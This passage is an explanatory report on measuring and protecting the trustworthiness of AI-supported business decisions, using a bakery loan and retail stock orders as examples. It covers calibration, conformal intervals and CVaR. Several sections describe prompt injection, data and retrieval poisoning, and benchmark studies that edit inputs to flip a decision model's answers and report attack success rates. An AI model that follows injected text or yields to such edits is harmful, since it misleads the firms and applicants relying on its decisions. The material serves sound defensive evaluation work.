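# Trustworthiness of AI-supported business decisions: how it is measured, and how it is protected against manipulation and drift

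## What makes an AI-supported decision trustworthy, and what can spoil it

Many firms now use AI systems for routine decisions such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit applications, proposing stock orders, routing customer complaints and approving expense claims. In some firms an employee reads the system's advice before deciding, while in others software acts on the output directly. Either way, the firm is answerable for the result and may have to explain it long afterwards to the person it affected.

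There is no agreed definition of a trustworthy AI-supported decision. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A working group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint technical committee, drew this definition from the contributions it received.

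Both texts describe systems, but researchers who write about business decisions have proposed other meanings of trustworthiness. *TRUST-ESD* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible action by its expected benefit, subtracts penalties for uncertainty and for the risk of heavy loss, adds credit for compliance with policy, and rules out any action that breaks a hard rule. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a credibility index based on how stable a system's explanations are.

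As a working definition, decision trustworthiness is the degree to which people can rely on a decision made with AI support to be correct for its stated purpose, within the rules, and checkable afterwards, including when someone tries to distort it. The last clause matters because a score can depend on unchecked data. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, take the firm's data as given when calculating their score, so a false figure produces a false score.

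### One loan application from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks a bank for £20,000 to replace her ovens. She sends source documents: bank statements, accounts and a tax return. Software, often a language model, reads them and fills in a form with the extracted facts, such as yearly income and existing debts. A model then uses those facts to estimate how likely she is to default. This model may be a decision model, which returns a choice, a yes/no probability or a score for software to act on, instead of free text. The bank's software turns the output into a recommendation with reasons, and a loan officer accepts or overrides it. The bank then takes action by paying out the money or sending a refusal. The outcome follows perhaps three years later, when she has repaid the loan or defaulted. If the bank refused her, it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

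A careful bank also keeps an audit record of the inputs, model version, output, reasons and human action for that decision. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) would add the effective date of each source and the name of the decision's final owner.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, write a chain of this kind as a series of functions. Let x be the source document and π the policy. Then:

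- s = E(x) is the extraction of facts;
- q = Q(s, π) is the question that software puts to the model;
- r is the model's response to s and q;
- e = I(s, q, r) is the interpretation of that response;
- y = F(e, π) is the final decision.

The model receives only s and q. It cannot see x or control what later software does with r, so its answer can be correct for the request it received while y is wrong for the applicant. The researchers demonstrated this in three small synthetic studies of Jev, a commercial decision model from the firm TypeSafe AI. They changed one link at a time and obtained wrong final decisions, counting an attack as successful only when Jev had answered the submitted request correctly. They assumed an attacker could control the link without explaining how, and they did not estimate how often such failures occur in working systems.

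### Trusted, worthy of trust, and right

Three questions about the bakery loan are easy to confuse: whether the loan officer trusts the system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether this particular decision was right.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the classic review of the first question, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the officer does with the advice. Trust and reliance can differ in ordinary office work. An officer with forty files and an hour left may accept a recommendation that she doubts, and a colleague who trusts the system may still find it quicker to decide by hand.

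Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit the controllers offered. Trust can also be too coarse. An officer with what Lee and See call high specificity of trust might rely on the system for salaried applicants, be wary of it for a bakery with seasonal income, and adjust when conditions change.

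A survey in which loan officers report high trust is little evidence that their AI-supported decisions are trustworthy. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people follow advice in the right cases. They also found that researchers had not yet agreed on how to measure that.

Trustworthiness is a property of the AI system itself. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", an explicit statement of what the model is supposed to do. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling that contract. One contract might require accuracy on loans to small businesses and another equal treatment of applicants of different races, and a model can fulfill one but not the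 other.

On this account, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to change how good the system is, for instance by handicapping it, and see whether users' trust changes. An officer who trusts the system because its screens look polished would keep trusting it after its forecasts got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even when the forecasts happen to be good. A bank could hardly run this test on live applications, since it would mean giving officers bad advice on purpose. Better judgement by the officer does not fix a poor model either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that it can at best improve how people use the system.

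None of this shows whether the bank was right to lend to the bakery. Suppose the bank earns £1,500 if the owner repays and loses £12,000 if she defaults. If the true default risk is 5%, the bank gains an average of 0.95 × 1,500 − 0.05 × 12,000 = £825 per loan, so it is right to approve, even though one such loan in twenty goes bad. At a risk of 15%, it loses an average of £525 and should decline, although 85 of every 100 such borrowers would repay.

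People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In the first experiment in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read short accounts of medical decisions, with the risks stated. In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the risk was the same. A replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same bias.

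Baron and Hershey still accept outcomes as evidence of a decision's quality when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, or when there is a run of similar decisions to judge. One default among the bakeries is almost no evidence. But if the bank expected 5 defaults in 100 loans and got 15, either the estimates were wrong or the economy had worsened.

The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that also puts process before outcome, lists four marks of a good decision: it fits the facts, fits the organisation's values, is practical, and can adapt to new information. A loan officer who relies on a convincing forged bank statement can reason well and still make a decision that does not fit the facts. By Baron and Hershey's standard, the later discovery of the forgery cannot count against her. The working definition does count the mismatch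 against the decision, because it covers the bank's whole arrangement rather than the officer's merit. If the bank could have confirmed the income independently and did not, its process was weak even if its staff acted sensibly.

### How each stage can fail

Outsiders can reach source documents more easily than any other part of the chain. A manipulated input is data, text or an image that someone has altered or planted to get a particular decision, such as a bank statement with an inflated balance. Prompt injection, a newer kind, is text placed in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a supporting letter might contain a line that leads the model to leave a debt out of its summary. As Dong and colleagues describe the general problem, content that should serve as evidence ends up steering how the application handles the request.

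Extraction can introduce errors by accident. For example, the software may read a quarterly figure as a yearly one, and every later stage then works from the mistake. An attacker who controls this stage can introduce the same kind of error deliberately. In one of the *DICE* studies, the researchers moved a credential's expiry date forward by at most five days in the extracted data, left the original document unchanged, and obtained approvals that the document did not support.

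The typical attack at the model stage is poisoning, which means planting false material in training data or in a document store that a system consults. False repayment histories in the training data could make one kind of borrower look safer than it is. The document store matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. If the bank's system fetches its lending policy from a shared folder, a single false page about which income counts can affect every application to which the page applies. Unlike a forged bank statement, which distorts one loan, poisoned material can distort loans that the attacker has no part in, months after it was planted.

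The reasons given for a recommendation can be true and still mislead if they had little influence on it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) reports an experiment on financial research that kept the facts about a firm fixed while increasing the irrelevant text around them from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The influence of a risk disclosure on the model's judgement fell from 3.2 percentage points to about the level of noise, although the model could still retrieve the disclosure and kept much of its ability to rank risks by severity. By the same mechanism, a bank's system might list the bakery's overdue tax bill among its reasons even though the bill had barely affected the score. The size of the effect in lending is unknown, but a reviewer would struggle to spot this ordinary error because the summary looks complete.

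That reviewer is the next stage, and she can stop a bad recommendation only if something about it looks wrong. If she sees the form but not the bank statements, she can't tell a false figure from a true one. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) point out in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* that an attack that fools the model can still fail, because a person may reject the advice. Of the 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks that they screened, only 9 dealt meaningfully with human factors.

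Errors at the point of action are the hardest to undo. *Never the Number* (2026) observes that a right figure can later contradict a wrong one, but an executed action has already happened. The bank can correct a credit file, but it may never recover £20,000 from a borrower who has disappeared. Two of the *DICE* studies show how a sound answer can trigger the wrong action. In one, software asked the model whether permission should be *withheld*, but the next program still read "yes" as approval. In the other, software applied a genuine approval to a record that had changed since the approval was given.

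Drift can make decisions less trustworthy even when nobody tampers with the system. It is change over time in the data, in the relation between data and outcome, or in the model itself, and it makes earlier test results unreliable. If flour and energy prices double, bakeries will default more often than bakeries with the same accounts did a year earlier, but a model trained on the earlier period will still give them the old scores. The bank will learn of this slowly, as the defaults come in. False records can also spoil decisions, because in the system that Qiu and colleagues propose, each finished decision enters a memory used for later applicants' risk estimates.

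### Who attacks, and why past accuracy is a weak guide

Applicants have the most obvious motive, because they want the loan, the job or the refund, and they usually need one favourable decision. A supplier may shade its delivery data to win larger orders. A competitor gains if a rival's system misprices its goods or turns away good customers, no matter which ones. Professional fraudsters treat the system as a source of income, and can submit many variants, see which succeed, and repeat those. Insiders may have sales targets to meet or a bribe to earn, and they can reach parts of the system that outsiders cannot, such as the document store or the software between the model and the final decision. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one link, which is most plausible for an insider or someone with an insider's password.

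These people all choose the cases they submit. Suppose a bank's system decided 98% of last year's applications correctly. That figure is an average over the applicants who happened to come. A fraudster looks for a case the system gets wrong, submits it, and then submits others like it. Accuracy on his applications is close to zero, while accuracy on everyone else's stays at 98%. If he sends five of every thousand applications, overall accuracy falls to about 97.5%. A bank with a thousand applications a month would hardly notice, because chance alone moves the monthly figure by about as much, and the bank can't calculate that figure until it knows which loans defaulted.

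According to Jacovi and Miller, a test can support trust only under the assumptions that the test data represent future cases, that little changes over time, and that the metric captures the contract. An attacker breaks the first assumption and drift breaks the second. The average result is still somewhat useful. It describes the honest applicants, who are presumably most of the bank's customers, and an attacker's search is limited because he cannot see the model and every forged document takes effort. Testers can also add hostile cases to the test. The result is then direct evidence about resistance to distortion, but only for the attacks that the testers thought of.

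### Five views and four questions

There are five main views on how to establish that a decision deserves trust. The first is that developers should test the model before use for accuracy and for calibration (agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right). The second is that each decision should have a score, so that doubtful ones stand out. Researchers who study people at work with AI judge the person and the system together. Security specialists want to protect the whole data path, from source document to action. Auditors and regulators focus on governance, which means clear responsibility and records from which someone else can reconstruct the decision.

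Supporters of these views disagree about four questions of fact: how much manipulated inputs change business decisions, whether human reviewers notice, whether a firm can detect drift and distinguish it from an attack, and which defences work and at what cost. Where a firm should spend its money depends on the answers. For example, if loan officers reliably caught manipulated recommendations, the bank would have much less reason to secure every step before their review.

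## The view that trustworthiness is tested in the model

Testers hold that a firm should find out how well a model decides before letting it decide anything. Anyone can repeat a test by putting its questions to the same model, and can compare models by asking a rival model the same questions. Testing is also cheap and gives results within hours, whereas a bank waits years to see how its loans turn out.

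In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, TypeSafe AI's decision model, on 37 public datasets. The test took 346,009 requests and five and a quarter hours, and it cost US$9.15, which shows that a broad test can be done on a small budget. They fixed the wording of the questions beforehand, sent the same requests to two open models and published every response. Other researchers can therefore recheck the results or run the same test on a new model, and they can repeat it more exactly than anyone could repeat an interview with a loan officer.

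Testers mainly measure accuracy, calibration and robustness, which is how well correct decisions survive when someone tampers with the input.

### Decision models

TypeSafe AI launched Jev on 15 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026). Kumari's *What is Jev?* (2026) reports the company's argument that software can use Jev's answers directly, without first interpreting prose.

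Developers can ask Jev three types of question. A Choice question has up to 255 options, and Jev returns a probability for each. A Score question places the case on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels. For a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a Noul, Jev returns the probability that the answer is yes. A bank might ask which industry the bakery belongs to, how complete the owner's file is, and whether her accounts show a loss. TypeSafe claims that Jev's confidence matches its accuracy, so software can act alone when confidence is high and pass the case to a person when confidence is low.

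OpenAI sells a similar service, the Decisions API, which checks conditions, selects from fixed options, and scores text and images against a rubric, according to its developer guide, *Decisions*. Willison (2026) notes in his blog post *Release* that it runs on a model called gpt-6-luna and costs 10 US cents per million input tokens, against 4.2 cents for Jev. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, a Ukrainian news item that relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI reconfigured an existing model for speed instead of building a specially calibrated one. The two services' probabilities may therefore not be equally good, even though the services look alike to a developer.

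### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a reference answer. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev was 95% to 99% accurate on film reviews, everyday reasoning and school science questions. It was less accurate on tasks closer to business. It sorted 79.7% of bank customers' messages into the right one of 77 categories and correctly judged the tone of 73.0% of financial news sentences. It was poor at deciding whether clauses in German consumer contracts were void, scoring 0.20 on a 0-to-1 measure that penalizes both missed clauses and false alarms.

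*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such differences. It tested 25 model configurations on 10,938 choice and yes/no questions, and Jev got 78.4% right, within three points of the best. Decision models did well when the input contained the evidence. But in medicine, finance and law, where a decision may need specialist knowledge, the best decision model was three to six points behind the best text-generating model. In a separate test on long documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. A bank that submits three years of statements will probably get less accurate results than a test on one-page summaries would suggest.

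Another weakness of public test questions is that a model may have seen them in training. Deußer and colleagues found a suspicious result on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet Jev scored 94.3% on subjects heavy in calculation and 91.3% on the rest, while both open models scored lower on the calculation subjects. Jev's score did not change when the researchers moved the answers to different letters, and it fell close to chance when they withheld the questions, so Jev had not simply memorised the options. The researchers still consider exposure to the questions the most plausible explanation, but they cannot confirm it without TypeSafe's training data. A firm can protect itself by keeping some of its own past cases offline and testing on those.

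A test result also applies only to the model version tested. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev 1.13. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 80.1% over 42 datasets for Jev 1.14, but it uses a different mix of tasks, so comparing the two sets of results does not show whether Jev improved. To find out, a tester could send the stored requests to the new version at little cost.

### Calibration

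Suppose a model approves 100 loans, each with a predicted 90% chance of repayment, and 78 borrowers repay. The gap between confidence and results is 90 − 78 = 12 percentage points. In the bakery example, the bank gains £1,500 if a loan is repaid and loses £12,000 if it isn't. With a 90% chance of repayment, the bank would gain an average of 0.90 × 1,500 − 0.10 × 12,000 = £150 per loan. At 78%, it loses an average of £1,470 per loan.

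Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. Testers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, then calculate:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × |accⱼ − confⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of answers in bin j, N is the total number of answers, accⱼ is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and confⱼ is their average stated confidence. If the model also gives 300 answers at 70% confidence, and 207 of them (69%) are right, the gap in that bin is 1 point and the overall error is (100/400) × 12 + (300/400) × 1 = 3.75 points. This overall error looks small, but the model is overconfident by 12 points at 90%, where a bank is most likely to let software act alone.

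*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) treats calibration as no less important than accuracy, because it lets a firm send low-confidence cases to a person. Deußer and colleagues found Jev's confidence useful for this. When they kept only the half of the bank messages that Jev was most confident about, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3%.

The quality of Jev's probabilities depended heavily on the type of question:

- For Choice questions, the calibration error was 2.8 points over all answers. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, however, and the plain average over 22 datasets was 6.1 points. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22.
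- For single yes/no questions, the error was 5.2 points, and Jev stated slightly too low a probability of yes.
- When one request contained many yes/no questions, most of them about rare features, the error was 16.8 points. Jev gave an average probability of 20.9% to answers that were yes only 4.1% of the time.

A firm that acts on every "yes" above 50% will therefore make avoidable mistakes. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples to choose better cut-offs, which raised Jev's score for spotting unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75. This did not help with the German clauses, where Jev could not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any cut-off to work. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) reports a similar correction for judging how relevant a passage is to a search. The correction had only two parameters and was fitted to one set of human judgements. It removed much of Jev's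 error and also worked on a second set.

It is less clear that decision models are better calibrated than other language models. Duan and colleagues measured an error of 5.3 points for Jev and at least 7.8 for every text-generating model, but those models had to write their probabilities out as text. When Deußer and colleagues read the probabilities directly from inside an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, its average error was 7.5 points, against 7.4 for Jev. Part of Jev's apparent advantage may therefore come from how testers obtained the other models' probabilities. Open decision models are also close behind Jev or level with it. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports an average error of 6.2 points for one of its own models and 6.6 for Jev.

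A model can have a low calibration error and still answer poorly. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, a small model called Kev-0.8B had a calibration error of 4.3 points, lower than Jev's, but got half of the questions wrong. Its error was low because its stated confidence was also low, in line with its accuracy. For this reason, testers often add the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the actual answer, where lower is better. Kev-0.8B scored 0.617 and Jev scored 0.287.

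Lending is a harder problem because the answer isn't in the material. A careful reader can answer most test questions from the text provided, but nobody can tell from the bakery's accounts whether the owner will repay. Duan and colleagues tested this kind of uncertainty with 100 questions in which the true probabilities of four options followed from simple counts. Jev picked the most likely option every time, but on average it gave that option a probability of 89% when the true figure was 36%. Qwen3.8-27B, which could reason in text before answering, was off by only 0.1 percentage points. The questions were artificial, and loan data might give a different result. Still, a bank should check Jev's probabilities against its own repayment records before relying on them.

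### Robustness and the attack success rate

Testers measure robustness by attacking decisions that the model first got right. The attack success rate is the share of those decisions that the attack turns wrong, and testers can count it in two ways:

- by case: the number of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by the number of cases attacked;
- by attempt: the number of successful attempts, divided by all attempts.

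Suppose a tester tries 5 times to change the decision in each of 10 correctly decided cases, and 4 of the 50 attempts succeed, spread over 3 cases. The success rate is 30% by case and 8% by attempt. The rate by case is relevant when a fraudster can keep resubmitting, while the rate by attempt applies to someone who has only one chance. Adding attempts can raise the rate by case but never lower it, so that rate means little unless the tester also states the number of attempts.

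Some decisions change without any attack, because Jev can return different answers to identical requests. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this first. Repeating a request unchanged turned 0.17% of Jev's correct decisions wrong, while the paper's attacks turned 46.3% wrong. Harmless-looking changes, such as synonyms or a new order of options, succeeded at most 9.1% of the time. An invalid argument for the wrong answer, with no command in it, succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% for a direct prompt injection. Using Jev's answers to improve the edits step by step raised the success rate on a sample of cases from 13.1% on the first try to 43.2%.

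Filtering answers by confidence gave only partial protection. When the researchers assumed that software acts only on answers with confidence above 0.8, 23.5% of the decisions it still carried out under attack were wrong. One weakness of the test is that 586 of the 862 reference answers were Jev's own stable answers. Three language-model agents agreed with nearly all of them, but people reviewed only 185 of the 862.

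### DecisionRobust

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test, with 30 model configurations for text and 17 for images. Its tasks come from public applications of decision models and from established datasets. They include filtering spam and unsafe content, choosing a software tool, routing customer requests, assessing security incidents, matching products to searches, predicting prices, judging a robot arm's grip, and reading tables, diagrams and screenshots. Film reviews and exam questions serve as general checks. The test includes no loan or job applications, and only 40 of its 1,332 text cases come from customer service, which is perhaps closest to ordinary office work.

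In the researchers' threat model, the attacker can edit certain text or sensor readings in a case, but not the question, the reference answer or the model itself. In the injection tests, the attacker adds a command to either the case material or the question, and adding it to the question takes more access. With images, the attacker can distort the picture or place words on it. The researchers made the text edits by trying variants on Jev and keeping those that moved its probabilities in the intended direction. The injections used four fixed wordings and needed no feedback from any model.

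An edit can also change the right answer. If someone rewrites a hostile film review until it is mildly positive, a model that now calls it positive is correct. Lan and colleagues therefore had two outside language models answer each edited case without seeing the reference answer. An edit counted as a success only if both still gave the original answer. For text edits on Jev, this check cut the success rate by case from 69.7% to 36.6%. The table gives the results for the six models the researchers used at this stage.

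| Model | Text edits, before the check | Text edits, after the check | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% | 54.4% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% | 64.6% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% | 86.3% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% | 47.9% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% | 28.7% |

The drop was largest where the right answer depended on fine detail. In a test of passages that differ by a negation, Jev's rate for Choice questions fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. The check is imperfect because an edit that leads Jev to a wrong answer may do the same to the checking models, even when a careful person would still see the right answer. The true rate could then be above 36.6%. Even so, a robustness figure without such a check may be about twice as high as it should be.

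The remaining failures are more than random variation. Of 37 customer-service decisions that Jev first got right, text edits made 54.1% wrong, or 24.3% after the check, while repeating each request eight times unchanged made none wrong. The most effective editing method needed an average of 5,756 queries per case, which would cost about 15 US cents at Jev's price if the requests were as long as those in the test by Deußer and colleagues. This low cost makes attacks affordable as well as tests, although an outsider would have to guess how the bank words its questions.

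Lan and colleagues then selected 141 text edits and 374 injections, favouring those that fooled several of the six models, and ran them on all 30 configurations. People reviewed every text edit in this smaller set except the altered sensor readings. All 24 newly added configurations made errors. Resistance to one kind of attack did not carry over to the other. Text edits succeeded least often against GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, at 11.4% by attempt, but 55.3% of injections made it return the attacker's chosen answer. The 11.4% also overstates the model's resistance, because it got only about half of the unedited cases right. The figure therefore rests on some 70 decisions, and attackers had fewer correct answers to change.

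These results do not give a fair ranking of vendors. On the selected text edits, the accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API fell from 91.4% to 77.9%, while Jev's fell from 97.9% to 27.0%. But the researchers built the edits by searching for Jev's weak points and then selected the ones that worked on Jev and five other models. The edits were not designed to attack OpenAI's model. A fraudster targeting a bank that uses OpenAI's service would search for that model's weak points, and nobody has measured how often those attacks would succeed. Attack success rates are also hard to compare across models, because each rate covers only the decisions that the model first got right, so different models are tested on different cases. The accuracy figures do not have this second problem. The injection column in the table allows a fairer comparison, because the wording was not shaped using any model, but four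 wordings are a small sample of what an attacker could write.

The image tests gave equally uneven results. After the check, ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and low resolution turned 25% to 47% of correct decisions wrong, depending on the model. In one case the models had to count the parcels that weighed no more than 0.7 kg. The labels showed 0.5 kg and 4.9 kg, but two models counted none after slight blurring. A customer could cause the same error by accidentally taking a blurry photo. Distortions that the researchers tuned against three models succeeded in 56% to 65% of cases on those models after the check, but in less than 10% on seven of ten others. Words placed inside the picture succeeded in 37.5% to 82.5% of cases after the check.

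### A model can pass and the decision can still fail

The main objection to this view is that firms do not use models in isolation. Duan and colleagues tested Jev inside a simulated customer-service agent for a shop and an airline. They had Jev choose each next action, which a language model normally did. The median conversation time fell from 267 to 161 seconds, but the share of tasks completed successfully also fell, from 77.6% to 66.1%.

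Small errors can add up to a drop of this size. The average conversation took about 13 turns. If every turn has to be right and each is right 98% of the time, 77% of conversations succeed. At 97% per turn, only 67% do. A one-point difference that would look trivial in a test of single decisions becomes ten points over a conversation. This is only a rough model, because real agents can recover from some mistakes.

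The surrounding software can also cause failures. Dong and colleagues obtained wrong final decisions even though Jev had answered every request correctly. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers individual decisions, not what happens downstream in a complete workflow.

Testers can reply that the customer-service result itself came from a test. If a test is too narrow, they can argue, it should be widened to include the firm's own documents, questions and software. Similarly, РБК-Украина reports that Diogo Almeida, the head of TypeSafe, is sceptical of standard benchmarks and advises companies to try models on their own workflows. Vendors have an interest in playing down public rankings, but the advice is sound. Testing the model alone is still worthwhile as a first filter, because a bank can reject a model that misreads plain accounts before spending money on anything else.

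Testing the whole process loses some of the advantages of testing the model alone. A bank that tests its whole lending process has to label its own cases and repeat the work whenever a vendor or its own programmers change something, and it can't easily compare the result with another bank's. Even then, it learns only the error rate for a class of applications. If 3% of decisions on small-business loans are wrong, the loan officer still doesn't know whether the decision on the bakery's loan is one of them.

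## The view that each decision should carry its own score

The loan officer cannot tell from an average error rate whether the system is right about a single application. Supporters of this view therefore want the system to give every decision a risk score, so that software can carry out the low-risk decisions and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

A stated probability is already a score of this kind, but it is only as reliable as the model's calibration, and many decisions, such as stock orders, need a quantity instead of a yes or no. Stock orders are easier to study than loans because a shop learns within days how much it sold.

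### From a forecast to an interval

Suppose a model forecasts that a shop will sell 100 tubs of yoghurt next week. The manager should order differently if such forecasts are usually within 5 tubs than if they are often wrong by 40. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to put an interval around each new forecast. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, split conformal prediction. For the shop, it would work like this:

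1. Take a trained model and some past weeks that it did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. Choose a measure of how wrong each forecast was. The simplest is the distance between the forecast and the actual sales.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the error in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 15 tubs.
4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it. A forecast of 100 becomes an interval from 85 to 115.

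Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If next week resembles the past 99 weeks, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 smallest. This reasoning works for any model, but a poor model will produce wide intervals.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability distribution (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*). A price war or a falsified sales record can break this assumption.

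An interval of fixed width is crude because some goods sell more erratically than others. In a refinement called conformalized quantile regression, the model first estimates a lower and an upper limit for each case. The conformal step then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose the shop's intervals contain the true figure in 95% of ordinary weeks but only 45% of holiday weeks, and one week in ten is a holiday week. Overall coverage is the promised 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but a manager who relies on the interval in a holiday week will be wrong more often than right. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), no method can guarantee coverage for the individual case without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Hullman and colleagues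 note that some applied papers nevertheless describe these intervals as "personalized". A firm can get closer to coverage for individual cases by calibrating separately for groups such as holiday weeks, but it then needs enough past cases in every group.

### The average of the worst cases

An interval shows how far off a forecast may be, but the manager also needs to know how much a bad week would cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It improves on an older measure, value at risk, which is the loss that only 5% of outcomes exceed. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) points out that value at risk does not measure how far losses go beyond that threshold.

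Suppose the shop simulates 100 outcomes for each of two possible orders, and the sixth-largest loss is £190 for both, so their value at risk is the same. The five larger losses for the first order are £200, £210, £220, £230 and £240. The second order's five are the same except that the largest is £5,000, because a whole delivery might spoil. CVaR is £220 for the first order and £1,172 for the second.

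The drawback is that CVaR depends on rare events. Two years of weekly sales contain only about five weeks in the worst 5%. *Combining Retrospective Approximation with Importance Sampling for Optimising Conditional Value at Risk* (2022) notes that the variance of the usual estimates is inversely proportional to the share of outcomes in the tail, so using the worst 5% instead of the worst 10% roughly doubles the variance. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated that investors choosing a portfolio by this measure would need an unrealistically large amount of price history for any reasonable number of assets. A shop that compares a few orders has an easier problem, but one bad week could still change its estimate a lot.

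### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A firm can use these measures to choose which decisions to refer to a person. Software might place an order itself if the interval is narrow and the CVaR is small, and otherwise ask the manager. For a yes/no decision such as a loan, the result of conformal prediction can be yes, no, both or neither. The bank can let software act on a yes or a no and send the other cases to an officer. Hullman and colleagues point out that "both" does not show which answer is more credible, so the officer has to judge that.

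Coverage is a poor guide to how such a rule will work in practice, as Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, shows. Suppose a bank tries three rules on 1,000 applications, and all three have 90% coverage:

| Rule | Single answers | Wrong single answers | Referred to an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 600 | 100 | 400, all marked "both" |
| C | 900 | 0 | 100, all marked "neither" |

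"Both" always counts as covered, because it includes the right answer, and "neither" always counts as a miss. Rule B therefore creates 400 referrals and prevents no more errors than rule A, while rule C prevents all errors with 100 referrals. Zwart recommends that a firm fix its thresholds on one set of past cases and count errors and referrals on another, so that it does not judge the thresholds on the data that produced them. His exact statistical limits apply to a rule chosen in advance, not to the best-looking of many rules tried on the second set.

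### How TRUST-ESD combines the measures

TRUST-ESD, the system that Qiu and colleagues proposed in July 2026, puts all of this into one number. For each possible action, it calculates:

S = αū − βσ̄ − γR̄ + ωG − μV

- ū is the predicted benefit, or utility.
- σ̄ is the uncertainty, measured by the width of a conformal interval around that benefit.
- R̄ is the risk.
- G is the share of the firm's rules that the action satisfies.
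- V is 1 if the action breaks a hard rule and 0 otherwise.

The Greek letters are weights. The system recommends the action with the highest score among those that break no hard rule.

The risk term has two parts. For the first, the system simulates outcomes and combines their CVaR with the probabilities of a loss and of a broken rule. For the second, it looks up similar past decisions in its memory and checks how far each fell short of its predicted benefit, how risky it turned out to be, whether it broke a rule and whether a manager overrode it. After each decision, the system adds an audit record to this memory, including the options it considered and their scores.

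In one example, an aggressive order had a utility of 0.812 and a cautious one 0.742. The aggressive order had penalties of 0.156 for uncertainty and 0.241 for risk, compared with only 0.052 and 0.071 for the cautious order. The cautious order also complied better with the rules, and its overall score was higher, at 0.698 compared with 0.524.

### What the retail tests support

Qiu and colleagues tested the system on two public collections of retail sales data, Rossmann and M5. For each store, product and date, the system chose among six actions, with orders ranging from 10% below the forecast to 30% above it. The table compares it with a rule that picks the highest predicted utility, and with one that also accounts for uncertainty and CVaR but has no memory or policy rules.

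| Method | Utility | Average risk | Risk-adjusted utility | CVaR | Compliant recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.836 | 0.284 | 0.704 | 0.369 | 81.2% |
| CVaR rule | 0.812 | 0.196 | 0.781 | 0.263 | 86.7% |
| TRUST-ESD | 0.818 | 0.162 | 0.815 | 0.218 | 96.7% |

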